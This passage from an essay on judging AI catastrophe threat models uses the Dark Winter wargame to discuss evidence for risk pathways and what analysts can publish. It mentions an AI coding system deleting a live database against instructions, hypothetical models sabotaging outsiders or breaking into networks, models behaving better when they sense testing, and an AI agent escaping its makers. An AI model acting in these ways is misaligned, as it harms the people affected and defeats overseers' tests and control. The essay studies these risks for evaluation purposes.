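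Nunn nevertheless treated the outcome as a discovery, telling Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that public health was now a matter of national security and that the country was unprepared. Perla and McGrady add that other exercises later applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to different diseases. Scientific American reported that an American plan to vaccinate 10.5 million people was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models. It called Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios, though this doesn't show how much the exercise influenced the plan.

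A lower rate wouldn't necessarily have made Nunn wrong. Disagreement over who may order a quarantine, for example, would cause problems in a small outbreak too. But players can't discover that an epidemic would overwhelm the country if the designers have already assumed that it spreads too fast to stop. In exercises about AI, the speed at which a system improves or spreads has much the same role as the transmission rate in Dark Winter. Organisers can find out how much the outcome depends on that speed by playing again with a slower AI.

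Perla and McGrady suggest that Dark Winter could have put its players under similar stress with a smaller outbreak, by choosing more vulnerable victims or by presenting only one or two cases and the fear of more. That would have avoided exaggerating the disease, but it would still have frightened people, and a frightened official may overestimate a risk even when every number in the scenario is right.

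### Evidence for a single step

Evidence for a step in a pathway can come from a test, a recorded incident or a historical precedent. With a precedent, the analyst doesn't have to argue for the step from scratch. For example, the NotPetya malware showed in 2017 that destructive software can spread around the world. But people wrote and released NotPetya, so it doesn't support a step in which an AI system acts without being told to. A precedent is also less useful if conditions have changed, as they may have for smallpox.

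Recorded incidents involve real systems and real victims. When an AI coding system deleted a company's live database against instructions, it proved that this kind of failure can happen. To work out how often it happens, analysts would also need to know how many times similar systems did the same kind of work without trouble, and nobody keeps a full count of those cases.

Tests let researchers control the conditions and repeat the attempt. However, Touzet and colleagues complain that analysts tend to quantify whatever they can already measure, when the causal scenario should determine what they measure. A standard test may also reflect several abilities at once, which makes it hard to tell which step of a pathway a high score supports. And a model may behave differently outside the laboratory, where it interacts with people and other AI systems.

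The conditions of a test matter a lot. Suppose researchers switch off a model's safeguards and give it a task, and it sabotages a stranger's work to complete it. When they ask the model separately about such sabotage, it answers that this would be harmful.

Ignorance would then be a poor explanation of the model's behaviour. The test would be good evidence that a model can act against an outsider even when it can recognise the harm. It wouldn't estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

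Suppose a newer model then behaves better in the same test, but also says that someone seems to be testing it. Its behavior may have improved in general, or only when it detects signs of a test, like the models that became less likely to start a war when Chupilkin told them he was testing their alignment. Researchers would have to tell these explanations apart before treating the result as an improvement.

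Now suppose that a model from another developer breaks into a simulated company network every time it tries, while nobody defends the network.

This second imaginary result would show what the model could do under those conditions, but not how it would fare against a security team that noticed it and fought back.

Evidence that a model can't do something may go out of date, because a newer model may succeed. An analyst who rules out a pathway because no AI can do one of its steps has to check that step again as models improve.

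### From steps to a chain

Neither of these two imaginary tests shows the same model both turning on strangers and taking over companies. An analyst who combines the most alarming result from each into one story has described a system that nobody has tested.

The test conditions also have to match those of the step in the chain. Each step begins where the previous one ended, and the earlier steps may have put people on their guard. A model that had just sabotaged someone's work might face blocked accounts and watchful defenders, whereas the simulated network had no defenders. An analyst who used the test's success rate in such a chain would probably overestimate the danger. But the test could also lead to an underestimate, because some real networks may be easier to break into than the simulated one.

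Dubber and Lazar's pathway, in which a state loses control of its own cyber agent, illustrates how much evidence is still needed. A successful break-in during a test would make it more believable that an agent could get into networks by itself. It would not be evidence that the agent could escape its makers, survive attempts to remove it, or do enough damage to kill large numbers of people.

A test in which one system completes two connected steps is stronger evidence than separate tests of each step, because it shows that the system can combine them. Researchers can use simulations to test longer parts of a chain, with defenders who respond and safeguards like those in the released model.

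Readers can reasonably ask analysts which steps in a pathway they have evidence for and which they are guessing, though they shouldn't insist on seeing the whole chain before taking a catastrophe seriously. The guesses tend to come near the end. Convergence Analysis considers it an open research question which threat models are both plausible and truly existential, so even a pathway with well-tested early steps may not lead to the harm its author has in mind.

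### What can analysts publish?

Critics could dispute Dark Winter's transmission rate because the designers published the numbers they used. Similarly, titotal found the faults in the *AI 2027* forecast by going through its code. If the designers or forecasters had kept their assumptions private, outsiders could have argued only about whether the conclusions sounded right.

Being open about a pathway to deliberate harm is risky. The hardest step is usually the one most worth checking, because the whole pathway may fail there. But a description detailed enough for a stranger to check that step could also help a stranger carry it out. Even a refutation can be dangerous, since explaining exactly why a plan would fail may show somebody what to fix.

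The simplest precaution is to describe the steps in general terms, as Meta does in most of its threat scenarios, but this hides which step is hard. A reader told only that "the attacker gains access" can't tell whether that would take an afternoon or is beyond anyone's ability.

Other organisations publish a conclusion and withhold part of the evidence, as METR did in its report on Anthropic. Readers can judge the organisation's reputation and past record, but they have to take part of the argument on trust.

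A third possibility is to show the full account to a few outsiders, as Google DeepMind did with its safety argument for one of its models. These reviewers can reject a bad argument without spreading the details. But there are few of them, and readers have to trust that they had enough time, knowledge and independence. The expert who caught the errors that Murray and colleagues had planted gave some evidence that he was paying attention. Readers usually get less evidence than that about a confidential review.

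Rubel's experience of military gaming is a reason for caution about closed reviews. He found that people had little incentive to criticise a game in which an organisation had invested heavily. There was also no accepted standard for telling a good game from a bad one, so organisational politics too often decided whether people called a game a success. An AI developer whose product launch depends on a risk assessment could create similar pressures. Outsiders often have the least to lose by objecting, but secrecy keeps most of them out of the review.

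Much of what readers need to know isn't dangerous, though. Dark Winter's critics needed to know the assumed rate of infection, which would not have helped anyone cause an outbreak. Someone reading about a test on a simulated network can see why the absence of defenders matters without knowing how the model got in. Analysts can nearly always publish the number of attempts, the conditions, the assumptions that affect the result most and the steps they haven't tested.

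The difficulty remains when people dispute whether a dangerous technique would work at all. A public answer either way could help an attacker, and a vague one won't persuade a sceptic. The public may then have to settle for knowing who examined the technique, exactly what they were asked, and whether any of them disagreed.
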